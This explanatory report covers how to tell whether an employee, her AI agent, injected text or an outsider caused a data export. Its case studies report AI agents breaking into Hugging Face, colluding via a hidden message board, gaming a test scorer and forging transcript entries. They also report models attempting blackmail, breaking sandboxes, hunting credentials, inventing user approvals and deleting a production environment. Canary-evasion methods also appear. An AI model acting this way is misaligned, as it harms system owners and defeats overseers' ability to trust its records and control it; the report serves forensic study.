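On 4 July 2025, an employee of the security company Pistachio noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, sometimes read a file without leaving an entry in the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes what he found. When a user asks Copilot to summarise a file, Microsoft normally logs a "CopilotInteraction" showing that Copilot opened the file on the user's behalf. This entry is a good delegation record because it separates the assistant's access from the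 user's own. But if the user asked Copilot not to include a link to the file, Copilot still produced the summary and no entry appeared in the log.

A dishonest employee could have exploited this easily. The lawyer who plans to join a competitor could have asked for summaries of confidential files without adding any file accesses to her baseline. It also happened by accident. The Pistachio employee discovered the vulnerability while testing a product that relied on the log.

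Microsoft classed the flaw as "important" and told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. On a call on 14 August, it said it had no plans to tell customers. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had reported the problem a year earlier, so the flaw may have been open for a long time. The OECD's AI incident database entry, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), reports no direct harm. That is only mildly reassuring, because a company would have used the missing log entries to discover any harm.

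A missing Copilot entry from before 18 August 2025 is poor evidence that nobody used Copilot to read a file. A hash chain would not have helped, because the entry was never written. The conversation with Copilot might have shown that the file was read, but Pistachio found that Copilot's chat history no longer included the exchange in which the problem first appeared.

### Asking the model provider to find the account

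A company may also have to investigate an agent running on someone else's computers. If a thief's agent made the 02:14 export with a stolen key, the company would see the export but not the account paying for the model. The provider would have the account and the model's inputs, but no reason to connect them with a theft. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to link such an agent to the account. An investigator plants a canary, a piece of distinctive content, where the agent will read it, and the provider searches its logs for that content.

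The protocol has four steps:

1. **Inject.** An authorised investigator, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, works out what the agent is likely to read. The investigator draws up a list of possible canaries, secretly picks a few at random and places them in that material.
2. **Request.** The investigator notes when the agent read the material, and sends the canaries and a narrow time window to every participating provider.
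3. **Search.** Each provider checks the sessions that were active in the window and counts how many of the canaries appear in each one.
4. **Return.** The provider ranks the sessions that reach a set threshold. It can warn or suspend the accounts behind them, or pass the results to the investigator for legal action.

If K is the secret set of canaries and D(s) is the set of canaries the provider detects in session s, the session matches when:

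|D(s) ∩ K| ≥ m

where m is the threshold. With m = 3, for example, at least three of the planted canaries must turn up in the session.

The simplest canary is an exact string, such as the made-up reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. One string is enough to identify a session, since no other session is likely to contain it. In the tests, a search found every string that reached the model. Some strings didn't reach it because agents often strip or summarise a web page before passing it on. Placing the string in visible text therefore worked better than placing it in the page's hidden data.

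An operator trying to avoid detection can have software rewrite everything the agent reads, which destroys exact strings. For this case, the researchers use semantic canaries, which are properties of the content's meaning or style. For instance, a caller might be angry and keep returning to a particular topic. Each property is common, but an unusual combination within a few minutes may point to one session.

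The table shows the results with five semantic canaries. "Rephrased" means software reworded all the incoming text. For "targeted rewriting", the software also had the full list of possible canaries and replaced any it found, but it had no record of which five the investigator had chosen.

| What the agent was reading | Canaries needed | Found, no evasion | Found, rephrased | Found, targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
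|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Websites in hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Rephrasing had little effect on the method except in conversations, where targeted rewriting defeated it most of the time. In theory, an operator who wanted to be certain of escaping detection would have to suppress 28 of the 30 possible conversational canaries, but a language model can check for all 30 automatically. Using nine canaries raised the share of conversations the provider found after targeted rewriting to 84.7%. The rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers in the messages, which would make most agents worse at their jobs.

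False matches are a bigger practical problem. If 10,000 unrelated conversations were active during the window, a false match rate of 1.5% would produce 150 wrong matches. The 10.6% rate for web pages would produce 1,060. A stricter rule for conversations, requiring six canaries out of nine, would cut the wrong matches to about 20 but find only 79% of the marked conversations. Semantic canaries therefore give the provider a shortlist to examine, and a match alone would be a poor reason to accuse an account's owner. The detection rates for web pages and hacking exercises may also be somewhat inflated, because the marked samples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the detector more text to analyze.

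The protocol works without help from the agent or its operator, but it relies on the provider to log each input with its time, session and account, and to keep those logs until the request arrives. The provider must also confirm that the investigator is authorised, search other customers' sessions and keep the request secret from the account under suspicion. An investigator who doesn't know which model the agent uses needs this cooperation from every likely provider. The protocol presumably wouldn't work for customers with zero-retention terms, and Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose models run entirely on infrastructure the operator controls. They tested the method on synthetic conversations, saved web pages and purpose-built exercises, so nobody yet knows how it would perform on a provider's live traffic.

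Canaries are also of limited use once an export has finished, because the investigator has to plant them before the agent reads them. If the thief's agent keeps coming back, the company could add a fake customer record and wait. The company may also be able to ask the provider to search for text the agent had already received, such as the export's reference number, because the researchers count any long string that is unique within the time window as a possible canary. This would work only if the agent passed that text to its model instead of saving the file directly.

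If the search led to the company's account with the provider, that would rule out most outsiders but might not identify the manager, because hundreds of employees could share the account. The company would then have to match the session's identifier to its own records.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, investigators had no such protocol when they had to identify the owner of a group of agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had run the attack from start to finish. It cited many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived computing environments, and software that seemed to be built on a security research tool. The company didn't know which model the agents used, and it didn't name an operator.

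Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline. According to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July. They took these from the agents' own logs on an outside computer that the agents had used as a base, then matched them to Hugging Face's platform logs. The company had copied some of those outside logs while stopping the attack. If it had only cut off the agents' access, it might have lost its best evidence.

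Hugging Face first tried to analyse the records with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

These agents used credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and others that they took from Hugging Face's systems during the attack. Nobody at the company had delegated any authority to them. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* observes that the agents relied heavily on exposed service credentials once they were inside. Under the wider definition of insider threat, this was a case of stolen accounts. It is a useful test of whether detailed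 records can identify an agent's owner, but it provides no evidence about accounts that an employee and an agent share.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been using them in an internal test of its models' hacking abilities. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains how the two companies made the connection:

- On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.
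- On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff traced this to the hacking test but saw no connection with Hugging Face.
- On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account on an outside storage service, where the agents had been keeping material. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack.
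- Hugging Face had also come across the same storage account, along with the network name of a software server that OpenAI ran internally.
- On 21 July, OpenAI publicly identified itself.

The matching credentials alone would have suggested a link but not proved it, since two separate attackers could have found the same exposed passwords. The shared storage account and OpenAI's own server name make a coincidence very unlikely. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same sequence, in which OpenAI asked for help revoking credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. The two companies were each investigating half of the incident, and therefore found the link through a routine request.

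Chocron and colleagues cite the case as an example of the gap their protocol is meant to close. The server name was a clue to the attack's source, but it is unclear whether Hugging Face had understood it before OpenAI called. A canary in one of the datasets the agents were reading might have identified them sooner, but only if OpenAI had searched its internal research runs as well as its customers' accounts.

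### What METR and Redwood Research added

OpenAI then let three outside researchers examine the agents' records, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report spending six days at OpenAI's premises studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

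Investigators found that the attacker was a group of around 700 agents. They were among about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart but that had been communicating through an improvised message board. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. Some agents assigned tasks to others, so tracing an action to its origin could mean following a series of requests between agents.

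The transcripts included the models' full reasoning, which Hugging Face didn't have, and they led to a different account of the motive. Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both accounts describe cheating, but the difference shows how easily an investigator can get a motive wrong from a record of 17,600 actions without the reasoning behind them.

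Even with this access, the records had serious weaknesses. The transcripts didn't record when individual actions happened, so the researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. They believe they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system the board ran on. The researchers think it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but they can't rule it out.

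Agents had also falsified parts of the transcripts. Believing that the scorer would read them, the agents worked out how to run one command while the transcript showed another. Over 7% of the transcripts, about 90, contained at least one such entry. All the examples the researchers found were small, obvious experiments, though a more skilful forgery might have gone unnoticed. An investigator who worries that the manager edited her agent's transcript should therefore also consider whether the agent could have falsified it.

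The researchers had too much material to read it all themselves, so they left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. The researchers saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but they aren't confident they would have noticed.

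METR took no payment for the work, though OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI also set the dates the researchers could examine and could redact non-public information from their report. The researchers did not check OpenAI's report or review how OpenAI investigated the incident. Their work is strong additional evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, but the detailed account of how the two companies discovered this comes mainly from OpenAI.

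## Deciding whether the agent, the person or an outsider is responsible

An investigator who has collected the logs, the agent's transcript and the model provider's records still has to choose between five explanations for the 02:14 export: the sales manager made it herself, she told her agent to make it, the agent overstepped its task, planted text steered the agent, or an outsider made it with a stolen credential. The company might dismiss her if she gave the instruction, but it might owe her an apology if the agent overstepped.

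### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Evidence it predicts |
|---|---|
| The manager made the export herself | Mouse and keyboard events on the database's export page, her usual device and network address, and no matching call in the agent's records |
| She told the agent to make it | A matching tool call in the agent's records, after a request from her for the customer file |
| The agent overstepped | A matching tool call after a request for something narrower, such as the weekly report, with no instruction to export in anything the agent read |
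| Planted text steered the agent | A matching tool call soon after the agent read an outsider's message or web page containing the instruction, and often a destination the manager has never used |
| An outsider stole the credential | An unfamiliar address or program, no matching call in the agent's records, and perhaps other attempts with the same key |

The agent's records, or a reliable actor label, can separate the three explanations in which the agent acted from the two in which it didn't. Within these groups, four pairs of explanations are still hard to tell apart.

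| Pair | Why they look alike | What could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's instruction and the agent's overreach | The same agent makes the same call with the same credential | A copy of her requests that she can't edit |
| Overreach and planted text | Nobody at the company asked for the export | A copy of everything the agent read that night, including messages the sender has since deleted |
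| The manager's instruction and planted text | She could send the planted message herself from an outside address | Who controls that address, and who received the file |
| The manager acting alone and a thief | Both use a valid credential, and the agent has no record of either | The device, or a key that can't leave it |

Even a perfect transcript may not show whether the agent or the person is responsible. Suppose the manager had written "get me everything we have on our customers by Friday". She may have wanted sales totals, or she may have wanted the customer file and been vague on purpose. The investigator would still have to judge which she meant.

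### The odds for the 02:14 export

The odds form of Bayes' theorem works for a transcript as it does for a log entry:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | overreach) / P(evidence | instruction)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that, before opening the transcript, the investigator thinks overreach by the agent is four times as likely as an instruction from the manager, so the prior odds are 4 to 1. The transcript contains no request for the customer file, as the investigator would expect if the agent overstepped. If the manager gave the instruction, the transcript would probably include it, but there might be a 10% chance that she gave it another way, such as through a memory file she edited by hand. The missing request is therefore ten times as likely under overreach, which raises the odds to 40 to 1. The chance that she ordered the export falls from 20% to about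 2.4%.

The same transcript would be much weaker evidence if it were an ordinary text file on her laptop, because a guilty employee might well have deleted the request. If she did give the instruction, the chance of finding no request there could be 50% instead of 10%. The ratio then drops to 2 and the odds to 8 to 1, which leaves an 11% chance that she ordered the export.

If the model provider's copy also lacks the request, the odds return to 40 to 1, because the manager can't edit that copy. Multiplying by 2 for the transcript and again by 10 for the provider's copy would wrongly give 80 to 1. The second record partly repeats the first, since both would lack any instruction she gave by another route.

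The starting odds matter just as much. If the manager has recently accepted a job with a competitor, the investigator might start at 1 to 4 for overreach against an instruction from her. The editable transcript would change that only to 1 to 2, so an instruction would still be twice as likely.

Comparing two explanations can also cause an investigator to miss a third. Suppose the investigator has ruled out both a thief and a manual export but hasn't yet checked what the agent read, and initially considers planted text as likely as an instruction from the manager.

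| Explanation | Before opening the transcript | No request, and she can't edit the transcript | No request, and she can edit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent overstepped | 67% | 78% | 73% |
| The manager's instruction | 17% | 2% | 9% |
| Planted text | 17% | 20% | 18% |

If the manager couldn't have removed the request, its absence almost rules out that she was responsible. It doesn't help determine whether the agent overreached or followed planted text, because the request would be equally likely to be missing in either case.

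### How often agents overstep

The prior odds of 4 to 1 in the example are the ratio of the rate of harmful exports that nobody asked for to the rate of thefts that employees order. Suppose a company's agents carry out four million tasks a year and one task in a million ends in a harmful export that nobody asked for, which gives an expected four a year. If one employee a year orders an agent to steal data, the prior odds are 4 to 1. They would be 40 to 1 if one task in 100,000 ended in such an export, and 2 to 5 if one in ten million did.

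Most of the public evidence on overstepping comes from AI developers' own tests. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. The models faced replacement or had goals that conflicted with their company's plans. Models from every developer sometimes attempted blackmail or leaked confidential documents, and Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs of one scenario. Anthropic had designed the scenarios to leave few harmless ways to succeed, and said it knew of no such case in real use. The experiment was an important early demonstration that an agent could act like a malicious insider, but newer models have since replaced those it tested.

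Anthropic's figures from November 2026 cover a less dramatic form of overstepping. Its researchers deliberately weakened a sandbox, the closed environment that confines a model during a test. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. If workplace rates differed in the same proportion, an investigator who started with odds of 4 to 1 that an agent running on Mythos 5.2 was responsible should start with odds of about 50 to 1 for an agent running on Mythos 5.

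Neither percentage is a workplace rate, because most office tasks don't come with a weakened sandbox and a useful credential just outside it. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Some tests make overstepping even more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes computer tasks that began at a login screen for which the model had no password. Every Claude model in the comparison tried to get credentials in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 made more serious attempts to get around the restrictions. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks accidentally rewarded guessing passwords and has removed those tasks from future training until it can improve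 them.

The rate was much lower when the model's use inside Anthropic was monitored. Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, usually to finish something the user had asked for, and the monitoring found no overtly malicious acts. But a completion is a single response from the model, and a long task can require hundreds. If a task needed 200 completions, and each had an independent 0.01% chance of a workaround, about 2% of such tasks would include at least one. The monitored traffic also came from an AI company and included test runs, so the rate in a sales department could be quite different.

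In two of the cases that Anthropic found, a model made up the user's words, which should worry anyone who relies on transcripts. In one, a sub-agent refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 then started another sub-agent with a message that claimed to come from the user and said the user had written the comments, although the user had typed only "post". In the other, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. A request in a person's name may therefore be the agent's invention, unless the investigator can trace it to a message from that person's account.

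A rate can vary greatly with the choice of denominator. The UK AI Security Institute switched off Mythos 5's cybersecurity safeguards and gave it internet access for a hacking exercise. The model went beyond the permitted scope and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company found no others as severe in about 481 million transcripts, a rate of one in 120 million. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed signs of internet access, so one in 2.3 million is probably a fairer figure. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests had found three of the four, or one in 47,000.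 None of these rates comes from work similar to a year of sales reports.

An investigator needs to know how often agents encounter planted text and how often it works. According to Stojan's *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (2026), the security company Check Point found that longer malicious injections made up almost 1% of the prompts it observed by May 2026. Anthropic reports that attacks on Fable 5.1 in a browser succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with its strongest safeguards. In coding tests, a more powerful automated attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, or 12.80% when a filter checked what the tools returned. Multiplying Check Point's figure by one of these success rates would not give a sensible prior, because the prompts came from a different setting and the coding attacker had practised on the same scenarios that Anthropic used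 to score it.

The coding results also show that an investigator can easily look up the wrong model, because the model named in an agent's settings may not be the one that acted. Anthropic's safety filters had passed about 64% of the requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through Opus 4.8's responses.

Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations have had agents exceed their intended permissions. The Alliance polled 445 IT and security professionals in September and November 2025, and the security company Zenity paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The survey covers real workplaces, but the 53% counts organisations rather than actions, so an organisation whose agent opened one folder too many counts the same as one whose agent exported a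 customer file.

Only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their permissions, and Zenity's chief executive concluded that violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". The survey doesn't support that conclusion, because the other respondents could include some whose agents exceeded their permissions only once.

A company could instead count its own confirmed cases for each agent and model version. That count would be more relevant than a laboratory figure but would take a long time to become informative.

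### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, an AWS service went down for 13 hours, and the cause is still in dispute. According to GeekWire's summary, the *Financial Times* cited four unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system. The agent reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder reports that a senior AWS employee told the newspaper engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem "without intervention" in at least two outages, which the employee called "small but entirely foreseeable".

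Amazon replied that user error, specifically a misconfigured role, had caused the outage, not AI. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

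Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Gizmodo objects that an agent made this mistake, even if a person could have made it too.

Much of this disagreement is about what "cause" means. If the press account is right, Kiro carried out the deletion under the engineer's authority, and the permissions allowed it. Amazon emphasises the permissions, while its critics emphasise Kiro's action. Each side also has an interest in its version, because Amazon sells Kiro, and employees who have to use the tool may prefer to blame it.

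The more important factual question is whether the engineer approved the deletion. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to the newspaper's text as reproduced in the online thread *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. If the engineer read a request to delete the environment and clicked "yes", the deletion was close to a human instruction, but if Kiro didn't ask, it was overreach, even though access controls allowed it. The session record should show which happened, but the public accounts don't include it.

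Employees also told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them and did not require the usual approval from a second person for these changes. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Peer review is a good remedy under either account because a reviewer can stop a bad deletion whether the person or the agent proposed it.

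A similar argument followed in March 2026 over outages on Amazon's shopping site. An internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages, according to press reports cited by Fortune (2026). Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. The deletion could have been a cover-up or the correction of a mistake. Companies should keep drafts of their incident reports so that readers can later see who changed the explanation and on what evidence.

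### Two ways to be wrong

If the company disciplines the manager for something her agent did, she may lose her job over a software fault. If it accepts "the agent did it" too readily, a thief may keep both the job and the customer file. A simple rule weighs one error against the other:

act against her if P(she ordered it) > W / (W + M)

Here W is the harm of acting against her if she is innocent, and M is the harm of failing to act if she is guilty. If the company considers dismissing an innocent employee nine times as bad as keeping a guilty one, it should dismiss her only if it is more than 90% sure she is guilty. At odds of 8 to 1 in favour of overreach, the chance that she ordered the export is 11%, far below that threshold.

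The threshold for suspending the agent's key for a day is much lower. If suspension would cause an innocent manager a twentieth of the harm that inaction would cause if she were guilty, the threshold is about 5%, so an 11% chance that she is guilty is enough. Suspension would also help if the agent had overstepped or an attacker had hijacked it. The company can therefore suspend the agent immediately and take more time to decide what to do about the manager.

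Many companies may struggle to clear an employee who is wrongly blamed for an agent's actions. Stojan reports that in a survey of 300 business leaders by the security company Arkose Labs, only 26% were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident.

Hiding AI use is weak evidence of misconduct. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 61% of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI. If every dishonest employee and 61% of honest ones hid their AI use, discovering that the manager had hidden her agent would multiply the odds of misconduct by only about 1.6.

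The excuse will also become less believable as employees learn that it works. In the odds example, the ratio was 2 because half of guilty managers would leave no request in the transcript. If the company always cleared people when the transcript showed no request, more of the guilty would delete their requests. Once 90% of them left no request, the ratio would be about 1.1, and a transcript without one would be almost worthless as evidence. An employee could also give a poorly controlled agent plenty of access beforehand, so that overreach by the agent seemed plausible later.

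The manager should see the evidence and have a chance to answer it before the company decides. She may know that a colleague also gave the agent instructions, or that the agent had tried to export the file before and she had reported it. Either claim would be easy to check and could change the odds more than another week of log analysis.

### Responsibility for careless delegation

A manager can be at fault for an export she didn't order. Suppose she gave her agent permission to export every customer record when it needed only sales totals, then turned off the prompts that asked her to approve each action. It would be reasonable to call her negligent if the company had trained her and told her not to do this. If she used the company's standard template with its default settings, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever approved the template. A sponsored article published by the professional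 body ISACA warns about agents that inherit a person's access and run unattended, and it ranks negligence above malice as an insider risk, but it offers no data.

A fair judgement should depend on what she could have known when she set up the agent. If ten managers configure their agents in the same careless way and one agent happens to export the customer file, all ten managers are equally at fault for the carelessness. Punishing only the unlucky one would teach the others to hide their agents. Stojan cites a survey in which 49% of employees used AI tools that their employer had not approved. A company that has tolerated the use of unapproved tools for a year is in a weak position to treat it as gross misconduct after an incident.

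Companies often haven't assigned responsibility beforehand, either. In the Alliance's survey for Zenity, only 15% of respondents said more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. An owner who knows she will have to answer for an agent has a reason to limit its access. But ownership should not make her liable for everything it does, because she can't inspect the model or prevent the vendor from changing it.

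A company will usually be responsible to its customers for what its own software does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong advice from its website's chatbot and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The company may be less likely to be held liable if an employee acted out of malice. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v. Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a supermarket chain was not vicariously liable for an auditor who leaked the payroll data of about 100,000 colleagues, because he had been pursuing a personal vendetta.

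An agent that exports too much data while preparing a sales report has no vendetta, so a company could hardly rely on the same argument. The company may therefore have a financial interest in concluding that the manager stole the file, which is a good reason to have someone outside her department, and preferably outside the company, review the finding.

Some legal duties begin before anyone knows who was responsible. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The company can report that the customer file has left its systems and supply the explanation later.

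### Limits on recording prompts

An investigator needs the exact wording of the manager's requests to determine what she told the agent to do and where it went further. A system that records every prompt will also capture her question about medical leave, her draft complaint about her boss and her message to a union.

In the EU, the GDPR requires an employer to have a legal basis for keeping such records, to tell employees what it collects and why, and to keep no more than it needs. Consent is a weak basis because employees can rarely refuse freely, so employers usually have to show a legitimate interest that the employees' rights don't outweigh. Information about health or union membership has extra protection. The GDPR also restricts decisions that have serious effects and are based only on automated processing. If the company dismissed the manager solely because a classifier had labelled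 the session "human", it would probably be misreading the statistics and breaking the law.

The European Court of Human Rights decided a closely parallel case, *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, in 2017. An employer had monitored an engineer's work messaging account, found private messages to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him. The court ruled that Romania had failed to protect his privacy because its judges had not properly examined whether the employer warned him that it might read his messages, how far the monitoring went, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. A rule against private use of an AI assistant therefore doesn't by itself entitle a company to read everything staff type into it.

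In Germany, an employer whose staff are represented by a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour.

American law gives employers more freedom. Federal wiretap law generally permits monitoring with an employee's consent, which companies usually obtain through a written policy. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice if they monitor email or internet use. Federal labour law protects employees who organise over pay or conditions, even without a union, so searching prompts for signs of organising could be illegal.

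A company can collect some evidence without reading prompts. Canale and Soulis designed their Agent Detector never to read content. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice that she has to acknowledge, and records the acknowledgement. That record would later be useful evidence that she knew the company was aware of her agent, but it wouldn't show what she asked the agent to do.

The company could record prompts in encrypted form and require two people, one from outside the security team, to approve opening them. Approval would require a specific suspicious event, such as the 02:14 export, and would cover only prompts from the hours around it. The company would also have to delete unopened prompts on a fixed schedule, perhaps after 90 days, and accept that it would sometimes discover a theft after the relevant prompts were gone.

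A less intrusive option is to leave the prompts on the employee's laptop and send the company only a hash of each one as she submits it, with random data mixed in so that nobody can guess short prompts from their hashes. The company couldn't read her requests, but if it later had grounds to ask for the transcript, it could check it against the hashes to detect deleted or altered prompts. In the odds example, this could raise the value of a missing request from 2 back to nearly 10. The company would still have to treat the hashes as personal data, and the manager could still destroy the whole transcript, though she would then have to explain why.
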